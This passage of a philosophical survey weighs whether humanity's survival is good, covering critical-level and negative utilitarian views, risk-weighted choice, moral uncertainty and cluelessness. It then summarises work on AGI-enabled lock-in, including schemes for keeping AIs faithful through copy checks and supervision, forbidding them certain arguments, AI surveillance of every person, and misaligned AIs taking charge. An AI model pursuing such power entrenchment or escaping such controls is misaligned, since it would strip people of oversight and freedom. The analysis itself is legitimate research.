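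The number of people now matters as well as the totals. If 950 people at +0.1 each shared the same 95 units of happiness and the five unhappy people stayed as they were, the future would be worth 90 − 955*c*. With *c* at 0.5, that is −387.5, compared with +40 in the original example.

This difference could matter greatly for digital minds. The economist Robin Hanson describes a future economy of emulated people where "spurs", copies that exist for minutes or hours to do one task, do most of the work. A spur could enjoy its whole life and still not live long enough to reach the critical level. Mogensen concludes that on this view Hanson's future looks like a moral catastrophe. It could be worse than extinction even if it contained no suffering.

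Average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare, can give the opposite result. The 100 people in the example have an average welfare of +0.9, so adding them improves the world if everyone else, including past animals and any aliens, has a lower average. If everyone else's average were −0.5, even a future with 40 good lives and 60 bad ones would raise the overall average. Most population ethicists find this implication very implausible. But when Mogensen and his colleagues asked non-philosophers to compare concrete populations, people tended to think it was good to add miserable lives when that raised the average.

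### Do miserable lives count against survival if happy ones don't count for it?

On the procreation asymmetry, adding a life that isn't worth living makes the world worse, but adding one that is worth living makes it neither better nor worse. The philosopher Nils Holtug argued that this view favours extinction. If people go on having children, a few of the children will be miserable, and the happiness of the others can't offset that misery.

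In *Do not go gentle*, Mogensen (2021) replies that Holtug, like Benatar, wrongly assumes that something neutral can't cancel out something bad. Mogensen also gives a direct argument, which we can adapt to the 100 people.

| | The 95 | The 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Never exist | Never exist |
| Modest future | +0.1 each | +0.1 each |
| Mixed future | +1 each | −1 each |

Everyone in the modest future has a life worth living, so the asymmetry implies that extinction is no better than the modest future. The mixed future seems better than the modest one, because the 95 gain a total of 85.5 units and the five lose a total of only 5.5. If extinction were better than the mixed future, it would also be better than the modest one, which the asymmetry rules out. So extinction isn't better than the mixed future.

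This is not yet a reason to want humanity to survive, because neutral additions can also cancel out gains. The argument also assumes that gains to the 95 can make up for what happens to the five, which someone who thinks nothing could make up for it will reject.

Under the asymmetry, it also matters who suffers. If each of the 100 people had 0.95 units of happiness and 0.05 of suffering, the totals would be the same as before, but every life would be worth living, so there would be no bad lives to count.

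### From five premises to one tortured life

Lexical threshold negative utilitarianism (LTNU) is the view that there is a level of lifetime suffering so bad that adding even one such life makes the world worse, no matter how many good lives come with it. "Lexical" means that one consideration takes absolute priority over another, as the first letter of a word does in a dictionary. On this view, if the five people in the example are below the threshold, the future is bad, even with 95 trillion happy people instead of 95.

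This sounds extreme, but Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives it from five premises that many people would accept:

1. For any two populations, one is better than the other or they are equally good.
2. If one population is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
3. People whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to which outcome is better.
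4. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living.
5. Enough bad lives can outweigh any number of good ones, even if each bad life is only slightly bad.

The argument starts by reducing the number of tortured lives to one. Suppose that ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones, but that one tortured life is no worse than a million slightly bad ones. Then two tortured lives are no worse than two million slightly bad ones, three are no worse than three million, and so on up to ten billion, which are no worse than 10^16. This contradicts the first assumption, so even one tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad ones.

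By the fifth premise, some number of slightly bad lives, say ten thousand, would outweigh the 95 happy people. One tortured life is worse than those ten thousand lives, so it outweighs the 95 happy people too. The same reasoning works for any number of happy people.

Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion. He thinks its most serious problem is that it seems to favour human extinction, or the extinction of all sentient life, since a long future would almost certainly contain at least one tortured life. He allows that the threshold could be so extreme that nobody ever reaches it. We might also have reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on how we rank populations. He still expects many people to find the implication unacceptable, so he considers which premise they could give up.

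Giving up the first premise doesn't help much. Without it, we can't conclude that no amount of happiness can outweigh even one tortured life, but there is still some number of such lives, perhaps ten billion, that no amount of happiness can outweigh. Mogensen cites an estimate that the expected number of future people is 10^28, so ten billion would be one person in a billion billion.

Someone who gives up the fourth premise could accept that a vast number of slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of unbroken agony. The symmetric total view implies this, and some philosophers don't find the conclusion repugnant. Others might say that neither population is worse. But if they keep the second, third and fifth premises, they must still accept that wiping out all sentient life would be no worse than a blissful future with enough tortured people in it.

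The most interesting option is to reject the fifth premise and say that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad ones could outweigh them. Lexical total utilitarianism gives each life two scores, one for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning and one for trivial pleasures and pains. It totals each score separately and compares the second totals only when the first are tied. If the 95 people score (1, 0) and the five score (0, −1), the total is (95, −5), which is better than the (0, 0) of an empty world. This would still be true with five trillion people at (0, −1) instead of five.

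If the five are tortured and score (−1, 0), the total is (90, 0), so good lives can outweigh tortured ones too. But Rhys Southan explains in a summary of the paper that if we keep the other four premises, one tortured life is still worse than any number of slightly bad ones.

The fifth premise also affects how good the world is now. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10,000 trillion living ants. Most animals live briefly and may feel very little, but if their lives are slightly bad and the premise is true, together they could easily outweigh all human happiness. If the premise is false, the best human lives might be worth having despite these animal lives.

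### Does this view have to favour extinction?

Magnus Vinding replies in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* that LTNU doesn't by itself imply that extinction would be good, because it compares terrible lives only with good ones. Someone could accept LTNU and also think that killing people, violating their rights or frustrating their deepest wishes is as bad as a terrible life. They could then oppose a war that killed everyone, yet think it acceptable for humanity to die out because people chose not to have children.

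Whether LTNU favors extinction also depends on facts about the future. It would give us reason to keep humanity alive if people were about to abolish suffering, as Pearce hopes, or would prevent more extreme suffering than they caused. Even the end of all sentient life might be bad if sentient life evolved again and suffered for hundreds of millions of years.

Vinding also questions whether extinction is as bad as it seems. Evolution may have given us a bias towards existence under almost any conditions. People may also associate extinction with mass death, although an earlier extinction would probably mean fewer deaths in total because fewer people would ever live.

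Vinding and Mogensen disagree about what we can learn from Omelas, Le Guin's city whose happiness depends on one child's misery. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with the people who leave because those people refuse to take part in a wrong, even though leaving doesn't help the child. When he imagines that the child lives in a distant country and that rescuing her would destroy Omelas as a side effect, he no longer feels that the city's happiness is too little to justify leaving her there. Vinding objects that a starving, imprisoned child is far from the worst case of suffering, and that the destruction of a city may seem bad for other reasons. He would ask whether it would be good to create both the city and the child in the first place.

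Vinding is right that LTNU doesn't settle the question of extinction on its own. But his replies don't help much with the example of the 100 people, because both observers already agree about the facts, and extinction in the example means that nobody is ever born, so nobody has to kill anyone. If the five lives are below the threshold, LTNU implies that the future is worse than nothing.

Mogensen takes the arguments for extinction seriously but still thinks it would be very bad, according to Qureshi and Wiblin's summary of his December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi.

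### The very repugnant conclusion

People who reject LTNU have to accept some unpleasant results of their own. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius found one that he called the very repugnant conclusion. For any world full of wonderful lives, the total view implies that some other world is better even though it contains far more people in pure misery, provided that enough others have lives barely worth living. With invented numbers, it could look like this:

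| | Lives at +100 | Lives at −100 | Lives at +0.01 | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy world | 10 billion | None | None | 1 trillion |
| Very repugnant world | None | 100 billion | 1,200 trillion | 2 trillion |

DiGiovanni, who disputed Brauner and Grosse-Holz's forecasts, also uses this case against their ethics. He thinks it highly plausible that a world where everyone flourishes and nobody suffers can't be worse than a world that contains vast numbers of people in nothing but agony. The total view violates that principle whether we add up happiness, virtue or knowledge.

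Giving suffering a moderate extra weight doesn't solve the problem. At a weight of 10, the misery in the second world counts for −100 trillion, but 10,200 trillion lives at +0.01 would bring the total back to +2 trillion. DiGiovanni sees this as a reason to adopt the stronger view that some suffering can't be compensated for. Vinding defends a similar position in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, pointing out that more happiness could be good yet unable to outweigh intense suffering.

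One can reject the very repugnant world and still think well of the 95 and 5. The most objectionable feature of the very repugnant world seems to be that huge numbers of almost worthless lives can make up for agony, but the 95 people have good lives. A critical level above 0.01 would make the barely good lives also count against the very repugnant world. Lexical total utilitarianism would stop trivial pleasures from adding up to anything important.

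DiGiovanni anticipates this and points out that a life can be barely worth living because it contains intense joy and slightly less intense agony. A huge number of those lives could still make up for pure misery, even if only intense joys can outweigh intense pains. He thinks the actual future might resemble a milder version of the very repugnant world, with an enormous number of miserable beings and many more who are happy or close to neutral. But he doesn't claim to have refuted the total view. Arrhenius proved that every theory in this area violates some principle that is very hard to deny, and DiGiovanni concludes that we should be very uncertain.

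### Pinpricks and thresholds

If no happiness can outweigh any suffering, a single pinprick would make an otherwise perfect future worse than nothing. A view that counts happiness but weights suffering very heavily has a milder version of the same problem, because enough pinpricks could cancel out a paradise. DiGiovanni replies that any view that adds up tiny amounts has strange results, such as the very repugnant conclusion. He also suggests giving absolute priority only to suffering above a certain intensity, so that pinpricks never add up to torture.

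That solution requires a threshold, and it is hard to see where the threshold could be. Suppose pain runs from 0 to 100 and the threshold is 90. One person in pain at 90 would then be worse than a trillion people at 89.9, though nobody could feel the difference. A low threshold would make the view nearly the same as caring about suffering alone, while a high one would allow enormous amounts of pain just below it for the sake of ordinary happiness.

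Vinding, in *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, proposes drawing the line where the sufferers themselves find their suffering so unbearable that no happiness could make up for it. This is less arbitrary than choosing a number. But he recognises that someone in a moment of ecstasy might equally judge that their pleasure outweighed even the worst pain, though he doubts that such states exist. People can also change their minds. Someone who found an illness unbearable might be glad years later to have lived through it, and it isn't obvious which judgement should count.

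Critics of thresholds often argue in small steps. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether it is worse for one person to be tortured for 50 years or for an unimaginable number of people each to get a speck of dust in one eye. Most people say the torture is worse. But a thousand people suffering very slightly milder torture seems worse than one person suffering the original torture, and a million suffering slightly milder torture again seems worse than the thousand. Repeating this step eventually leads to the specks. *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) agrees with Yudkowsky that enough specks would be worse than the torture.

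DiGiovanni answers that reasoning in small steps can lead to absurdity elsewhere too. It seems reasonable to accept a very slightly lower chance of a vastly bigger prize, but if we do so often enough, we end up trading a certain good for an almost nonexistent chance of an astronomical one. Someone who refuses to go that far has to stop at some step, and may think it no stranger to stop somewhere between torture and a dust speck. This is a fair defence of thresholds in general, but it doesn't establish where one should be.

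### Can we trust intuitions about huge numbers?

People who think enough happiness can outweigh any suffering often accuse their opponents of scope neglect, the tendency to react to a trillion lives much as we would to a million. If we can't imagine how much happiness a trillion good lives contain, we will naturally feel that it can't make up for something terrible we can imagine.

DiGiovanni accepts that this is some reason for doubt but thinks other biases favour happiness. A species that thought life wasn't worth its pains would be unlikely to survive, so evolution may have made us too willing to accept pain. And when people endure pain for something good in daily life, the good thing often prevents or relieves other pain, so it's hard to tell whether they value happiness itself enough for it to outweigh suffering.

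Scope neglect is a serious problem for LTNU, because the view depends on the claim that *no* number of good lives would be enough. It is also a problem for opponents of LTNU who reject the very repugnant conclusion, since nobody can imagine 1,200 trillion lives, however dull. Mogensen's fourth premise has the same problem, as it compares torture with *any* number of slightly bad lives. But scope neglect can't explain all of the disagreement. A hundred people are easy to imagine, and some of us would still say that the happiness of 95 of them could never make up for the torture of the other five.

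## How should we choose when survival could turn out very good or very bad?

Even after deciding how much suffering matters, we still have to decide how much risk to accept. Suppose survival has a 60% chance of leading to a future worth +100 and a 40% chance of leading to one worth −100, while extinction counts as zero. The expected value of survival is 60 − 40 = +20, so by that measure it is better than extinction. But a cautious person might accept these figures and still not want to take a 40% chance of a terrible future.

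Philosophers disagree about whether such caution is reasonable. Some also doubt that we know enough about ethics to assign values to the outcomes, or enough about the future to assign them probabilities.

### Giving extra weight to the worst outcome

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) describes a birdwatcher, Sheila, who enjoys every new species equally. She can visit a nature reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, at 50, but choosing the first seems sensible.

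The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows for choices like Sheila's. It starts from the value of the worst outcome and adds what we could gain by getting a better one. Ordinary expected value multiplies that gain by its probability *p*. Buchak multiplies it by r(*p*), where r is a function that represents a person's attitude to risk and rises from 0 to 1 as *p* does. For a gamble with two outcomes,

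risk-weighted value = bad outcome + r(p) × (good outcome − bad outcome).

If r(p) = p, the result is just the expected value. A risk-averse person's function gives lower numbers, as r(p) = p² does. Survival in the example is then worth

−100 + 0.36 × 200 = −28,

so extinction is better. The good future now gets 36% of the weight and the bad one 64%. With this function, the chance of the good future would have to be above about 71% for survival to be worth the risk.

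Risk aversion is different from giving suffering extra weight. A risk-averse person who counts happiness and suffering equally would still value a future with 95 happy lives and 5 miserable ones at +90 if that outcome were certain.

Not everyone accepts that Buchak's theory describes rational choices. *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (Buchak 2020) replies to Rachael Briggs and Pettigrew, who had both argued that only people who maximise expected utility are rational. A commenter on *Longtermism, risk, and extinction*, a forum version of Pettigrew's later paper, suggests that Sheila may be avoiding the regret she would feel if she gambled and saw nothing. If we count that regret, expected utility theory can also recommend the safe reserve. This explanation works less well for human survival, because the −100 assigned to a terrible future would already include any regret people felt in it.

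### The Quiet End Foundation

Pettigrew uses Buchak's theory to challenge longtermism, the view that ensuring a long and good future is among our most urgent priorities. He imagines four futures. In the long ones, about ten billion people are alive at any time for a billion years. One unit of value is a year of extremely happy human life. The last column shows the result of applying a moderately risk-averse function to his figures.

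| Future | Value | Probability | Weight if r(p) = p^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10^11 | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | About 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 6.7 million |

A donor can do nothing or give to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other futures rise or fall in proportion. Giving to the Happy Future Fund has by far the highest expected value, adding about a billion units, compared with about 7,000 for saving the lives of a hundred young children.

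With the risk-averse function, the ranking reverses, so the Quiet End Foundation is now best and the Happy Future Fund is worst. The miserable future is a hundred times less likely than the happy one but gets nearly five times as much weight, so making the miserable future less likely matters more than making the happy one more likely.

This result comes more from discounting the happy future than from fear of the miserable one. In this model, a moderately cautious function increases the weight of the miserable future by only half. It cuts the weight of the happy future, which is unlikely, by a factor of about 300, leaving it almost no influence on the choice.

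A person with this attitude to risk would rather see 36 new species for certain than take an even chance of 100 or none, which isn't unusually cautious. Mogensen calculates that, on Pettigrew's figures, any exponent above about 1.38 makes extinction preferable to survival. Changing the initial probability of extinction doesn't help the longtermist, but adding value for art and knowledge might. If this made the happy future three times as valuable, someone with an exponent of 1.5 would again choose the Happy Future Fund. With an exponent of 1.6, even a happy future eight times as valuable would not be enough.

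Pettigrew doesn't recommend giving money to hasten extinction. He writes "I confess, I don't know" about the overall conclusion of his argument, and hopes only that people will think harder about the place of risk in moral decisions. Longtermists who find the conclusion absurd still have to say which of his assumptions they reject.

### Other ways to avoid a miserable future

A cautious person can try to improve a dangerous future instead of choosing between it and extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) point out in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* that, whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to turn a possible miserable future into a good one than to replace it with extinction. In the 60–40 example, moving ten percentage points of probability from the bad future to extinction raises the risk-weighted value from −28 to −15, while moving them to the good future raises it to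 −2.

This matters only if people can improve the odds that survival turns out well. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh concede that threats such as permanent totalitarianism could be difficult to eliminate permanently. But a quiet end would also be difficult to bring about. Voluntary extinction would require everyone to stop having children, and even the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement has resigned himself to failure. More realistic methods, such as war or powerful biological weapons, might leave survivors in a worse world and so make the miserable future more likely.

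They also show that risk aversion can lead to very strange advice. Suppose there are two planets, ours and a neighbour. Wherever civilisation exists, it has a 70% chance of becoming a utopia worth +100 and a 30% chance of becoming a dystopia worth −100, with the same outcome on both planets. With r(p) = p², civilisation on one planet is worth −2, so a risk-averse person would reject the gamble. We could end humanity now, or wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting us prevent civilisation on the other planet before we end our own.

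The risk-weighted value of ending humanity now is −2, while the value of waiting is −15.5, even though waiting might stop an unacceptable gamble elsewhere. Waiting is worse because the chance of leaving both planets empty adds a middle outcome, which takes more weight away from the utopia than from the dystopia. So a person who wants extinction because survival is too risky would have a reason not to wait for the chance to prevent the same risk elsewhere. Someone who simply wants to prevent suffering could reach the opposite conclusion.

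### Whose attitude to risk should count?

So far, Pettigrew's argument applies only to risk-averse people. He extends it to everyone with an example in which eight hikers are roped together on a mountain and their leader must decide whether to continue. If she falls, she will badly injure the whole group. Five of the hikers would accept the danger for a chance to reach the summit, but three would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back whatever her own attitude to risk, because people who expose others to harm should give extra weight to the most cautious among them. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so anyone choosing on their behalf may have to be cautious.

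Kowalczyk and Venkatesh instead explain the hikers example by the leader's duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a consenting patient, even without knowing how the patient feels about risk in general.

Future people present a further problem because our choices affect which of them exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone who could have a child in her turbulent twenties or her stable thirties. The earlier child would have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life and would grow up risk-averse. The later child would certainly have a satisfactory life and would grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, if she follows that child's attitude to risk, she will conclude that she should have had the other.

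In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2024) objects that Pettigrew's method doesn't really respect other people's attitudes. His example is a lottery with 100 tickets, in which Afryea and Beom-seok both have the function r(p) = p². The figures are levels of welfare.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy: Afryea, Beom-seok | 2, 0 | 5, 2 | 0, 2 |
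| Second policy: Afryea, Beom-seok | 2, 0 | 2, 5 | 2, 0 |

Both people prefer the second policy. It guarantees Afryea 2, and it gives Beom-seok a chance of getting 5 while only slightly reducing his chance of getting anything. But total welfare is the same under both policies whichever ticket comes up, so Pettigrew's method, which applies a shared attitude to the total, ranks the policies equally. Mogensen thinks that respecting Afryea and Beom-seok means considering how risky each policy is for each of them, and therefore choosing the second.

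That approach fails when we apply it to the far future. We can't calculate how good a gamble is for a person who may never exist, because a nonexistent person has no level of welfare, not even zero. Some philosophers do assign zero, but Mogensen finds this as hard to believe as the idea that logic has a temperature.

Pettigrew replies that we need to justify to people only the attitude to risk we use, not every choice we make with it. Mogensen answers that even this would be a duty of respect, separate from the aim of bringing about the best outcome. If so, the extended argument could persuade only people who reject the pure consequentialism that Pettigrew set out to challenge. Pettigrew's original argument, for people who are risk-averse, is unaffected.

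### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

Pettigrew's model makes extinction look safe, although AIs or aliens might take our place. Mogensen adds that even if nothing survived on Earth, the amount of happiness and suffering elsewhere would still be uncertain, and that this uncertainty can change a risk-averse person's choice.

Suppose that the rest of the universe is equally likely to be worth −1,000, −500, 0, +500 or +1,000, whatever happens on Earth. If we add the 60–40 gamble to these invented figures and use r(p) = p², the universe has a risk-weighted value of −400 if humanity goes extinct and −389.6 if it survives. Survival is now about 10 points better than extinction, whereas it was 28 points worse when we considered Earth alone. This is because a bad future on Earth is no longer always among the worst possible outcomes, since Earth could be miserable in a universe that was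 wonderful overall.

Mogensen applies the same reasoning to Pettigrew's model. He makes the very crude assumption that the rest of the universe has a 60% chance of being worth nothing, a 20% chance of being worth 10^25, and a 20% chance of being worth −10^25. Survival then beats extinction for whole-number exponents up to 21, an exponent that represents extreme caution. On Buchak's theory, if we care about total welfare everywhere, guesses about distant aliens can decide whether humanity should take a risk with its own future, though this seems odd.

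They can matter in ordinary decision theory too. When a gamble has infinitely many possible outcomes, natural extensions of the standard axioms require utility to have upper and lower limits, so extra happy lives must eventually add less and less. Mogensen considers an S-shaped utility curve that is steepest at the value of an empty universe. Someone using this curve would be risk-averse about human survival if the universe was already very good, and would welcome the risk if it was very bad.

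### When one moral view outweighs the rest

Uncertainty about ethics creates a similar choice. We could adopt the moral view that seems most likely to be right and ignore the others. Among philosophers who think that moral uncertainty should affect our choices, a more popular approach is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. For each option, we multiply the value that each view assigns to it by our confidence in that view and add up the results, then choose the option with the highest total.

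Suppose someone is 80% confident in the symmetric total view, which puts the future with 95 happy lives and 5 miserable ones at +90. They are 20% confident in a view that gives suffering 100 times as much weight, which puts it at −405. The expected choiceworthiness of that future is

0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−405) = 72 − 81 = −9.

This person should prefer extinction despite being 80% confident that the future is good. If the second view gave suffering 1,000 times as much weight, less than 2% confidence in it would be enough to reach the same conclusion. If it held that no amount of happiness could outweigh suffering, any confidence in it at all might be enough.

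The calculation implicitly assumes that a unit of happiness has the same value on both views. We could equally assume instead that a unit of suffering has the same value on both. The second view would then give happiness a hundredth of its previous weight, and the future would be worth 0.95 − 5 = −4.05 on that view. The expected choiceworthiness rises to about +71, although the person's confidence in each view and each view's ranking of the options have not changed.

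Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord found that a larger existing population can also make a critical-level view outweigh average utilitarianism, provided the exchange rate between the two views stays fixed. Adding a person to a world of ten people can noticeably change average welfare, but adding the same person to a world of ten billion barely affects it. On a critical-level view, the person adds or subtracts the same amount of value in both worlds.

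MacAskill and his colleagues propose rescaling views that we can't otherwise compare, so that the values each view assigns to the available options have the same spread. When there are only two options, the same amount is then at stake on every view, and the result depends on how confident we are in each side. The person in the example would choose survival by 80% to 20%. The result can still differ from following the most likely view. Someone with 40% confidence in a view that favours survival and 30% in each of two views that favour extinction would choose survival if they followed the most likely view, but would choose extinction by 60% to 40% if they used the rescaled values.

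Rescaling prevents extreme views from dominating, but it also means that a view on which extinction would be slightly regrettable counts for as much as one on which survival would be a cosmic disaster. People who think the size of the stakes should matter have to accept some domination, because preventing it requires ignoring some real differences in stakes.

The same approach can apply to uncertainty about risk. Someone equally confident that we should maximise expected value and that we must use r(p) = p² might average the two results for the 60–40 gamble, getting 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−28) = −4. Even partial belief in risk aversion can therefore favour extinction. Mogensen notes that this argument works only if risk aversion is required. If Buchak's theory merely permits it, maximising expected value is acceptable on both theories and so is the safer choice.

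### A probability of one half, or no probability at all

All these methods need probabilities, and it is hard to see how we could get reliable ones for the far future. Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of experts' political predictions fell towards chance within about five years. Estimates of the value of survival often cover hundreds of millions of years.

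Kruus considers the case where we know nothing about how good the far future will be. We could then treat good and bad futures as equally likely, which would make the far future's expected value zero. Preventing extinction would then matter mainly because it saves people alive today. In one well-known estimate of the value of reducing biological risks, this assumption cuts the years of life at stake from 10^16 to 4 × 10^11. Kruus concludes that the best global health charities would be more cost-effective than reducing these risks on nearly every version of the estimate.

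But a very small change in the odds would overturn that conclusion. Kruus calculates that if 10^18 people may live in the future, a 50.01% chance of a good future is enough to make survival astronomically valuable. A 49.99% chance would make it astronomically bad.

Not knowing the chances is also different from knowing that they are equal. We have good evidence that a fair coin lands heads half the time, but no comparable evidence about civilisation in a million years. Some philosophers therefore represent deep uncertainty with a range of probabilities. If every probability from 40% to 60% is defensible and the possible futures are worth +100 and −100, the expected value of survival ranges from −20 to +20. Under a common rule, one option is better than another only if it is better at every probability in the range, so in this example neither survival nor extinction is better.

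This isn't the same as a tie, which any small improvement would break. Suppose we could make survival one unit better however it turns out. At exactly 50%, survival would then be worth +1, so it would be better than extinction. With the range, it would be worth between −19 and +21, and we still couldn't rank it against extinction. A project that cut extinction risk by one percentage point would likewise be worth between about −0.2 and +0.2.

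DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that our actual situation is like this or worse. We can't conceive of many of the futures that matter, so we can't trust our intuitions to account for them. *Cluelessness*, a summary of the argument, concludes that we aren't justified in preferring any action to any other if we judge impartially by all the consequences. That would undermine the case for both the Happy Future Fund and the Quiet End Foundation.

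The crucial question is how wide the range should be. If it ran from 52% to 62%, survival would be better throughout. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument that people will want good outcomes more often than bad ones is some reason to raise the lower end, but DiGiovanni can answer that it covers only the considerations we have thought of. In *Announcing*, Tremlett and Aldred (June 2026) invited essays in reply to DiGiovanni and offered up to $50,000 for an original solution or a decisive critique.

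### Acting without knowing the long-term effects

A common reply is that effects we can't predict give us no reason either way, so we should decide by the effects we can predict. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* defends this for ordinary acts such as saving a child's life, but sets aside work on existential risk. *The Cluelessness Objection* mentions existential risk as a possible exception to cluelessness, because longtermists think reducing it has robustly positive expected value. That can't reassure anyone who doubts that survival is good on balance, because they doubt that this expected value is robustly positive.

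*Bracketing Cluelessness* appeals to the common-sense idea that we should act on the consequences we aren't clueless about. It considers donations to a malaria charity, which could eventually speed up economic development or damage the environment. If we applied the same idea to extinction, we would set the far future aside and count mainly the deaths of people alive today.

Vinding suggests a way for consequentialists to get similar guidance in *Reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, a 2025 essay. He doubts that we are completely clueless about long-term consequences, but asks what would follow if we were. Suppose someone has 95% confidence in a view that counts all consequences forever, and 5% in one that counts only those we can realistically assess. The first view would not favor any option, so the person could follow the second despite having little confidence in it. In one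 illustration, which discounts the future and assumes steady population growth, 99% of the value we can influence lies within the next 700 years.

Considering only foreseeable consequences gives practical advice, but the advice depends on how far ahead we look. Over the next 50 years, extinction would mainly mean billions of early deaths. Over 700 years, survival could also mean vast numbers of digital workers or new settlements in space, and the original disagreement would return. Two people who both take this approach might therefore still disagree about extinction.

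In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding proposes virtue as another basis for action. He imagines a general who could stop soldiers from torturing people but has no idea how this would affect the distant future. A compassionate person would stop the torture anyway. Vinding thinks virtue can also guide larger efforts, such as choosing a charity with a good record of preventing suffering over a random one. However, Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, warns that cluelessness may threaten non-consequentialist ethics too. A compassionate person would surely try to stop a pandemic that was about to kill everyone, but it is much less clear whether she would want humanity to settle other stars.

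## Could the values of this century last for millions of years?

Nobody can foresee how most of what people do today will affect the distant future, but if humanity goes extinct, it clearly won't come back. An improvement in people's values might disappear within a few generations. Anyone who would prioritize improving the future over preventing extinction therefore needs a reason to think the improvement would last.

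Suppose humanity will last ten million years if it gets through the present era, and each year is worth one unit. A project that lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds 100,000 units. A reform that makes life 10% better for 200 years adds 20. If the same reform lasted all ten million years, it would add a million units, ten times as much as the extinction project.

Lock-in could make either a reform or an atrocity last that long. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines lock-in by what an extremely well-informed observer could predict. A feature of the future becomes locked in when its long-run outcome goes from notably uncertain to much less uncertain. Extinction is a form of lock-in under this definition. Toby Ord's alternative requires that key aspects of civilisation be almost impossible to change, but this definition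 needs to specify who would be unable to change them. A dictator could abolish the regime at any time, yet the observer might be sure that this would never happen.

### Storing values, acting on them and defending them

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in would be feasible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their argument doesn't depend on superintelligence.

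To last, an institution has to preserve an understanding of its purpose. Writing preserves only part of what people think. For example, we can't ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never imagined. With AGI, an institution could store whole minds, either uploads of its founders or AIs that had spent years discussing difficult cases with them. When a new dilemma came up, it could run one of these minds and ask for a ruling.

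Copying protects the stored minds from decay. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being corrupted before the next check. If the institution keeps three copies and trusts the majority, the majority will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000. With five copies, that falls to about 1 in 100,000. These figures hold only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them far enough apart that no single earthquake could destroy them all.

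The institution also needs someone to act on its values. Human officials have always had desires of their own, but AIs might not if engineers solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI pursue the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and his colleagues think lock-in requires only an easier version of the problem, because AIs no smarter than humans would be enough and an institution without rivals could use slow, expensive checks. They expect misaligned AIs to end up in charge if engineers fail even at this easier version, so human politics wouldn't carry on as before.

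An AI that started with the right values might still lose them, because it has to keep learning about a changing world and learning could alter what it wants. For each important decision, the institution could restart several copies of the unchanged original, give them the same information in different orders, and check whether they agreed. It could also have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. If some argument reliably changed the AIs' minds, the institution could forbid them to think about it, or in the extreme case halt philosophy and technology altogether. Treating minds this way might be a moral catastrophe if the AIs have moral status, but unscrupulous rulers could do it anyway.

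Finally, the institution has to survive attacks and disasters. In this scenario, it begins with unchallenged military and economic power. Huge asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten humanity mainly by blocking sunlight with dust, but AIs running on nuclear power could manage without sunlight for a few years. To prevent revolts, the institution could assign an AI to watch every person. Renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, and the price is likely to fall. Less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as nobody could build weapons of mass destruction or leave to found a rival power in space. Aliens could still overthrow the institution, but it probably wouldn't meet any for billions of years.

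The authors consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, but are less sure that AIs would stay faithful. They are most confident that lock-in could last millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation willing to stagnate could avoid most situations that would lead it to change. Leaving aliens aside, they think it's more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years.

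### Why past regimes didn't last

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before foreign armies destroyed it. Outsiders can also weaken a regime by example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. A world government would have no outsiders to do either. No world government has ever existed, but for most of history nobody had the technology to run one, so this is weak evidence about the future.

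Ageing and death force every ruler to hand over power, and a successor may want something different. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Medicine might end ageing, and AIs don't age. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and his colleagues also cite, suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. If that is right, most dictators lose power for other reasons, which ending ageing would not remove.

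New technologies and ways of living can also favour new values. Farming brought people into larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. This kind of change would end at technological maturity, when people had made every major invention. It might become much less important long before then if one coalition was so far ahead that no invention could help a weak faction overtake it.

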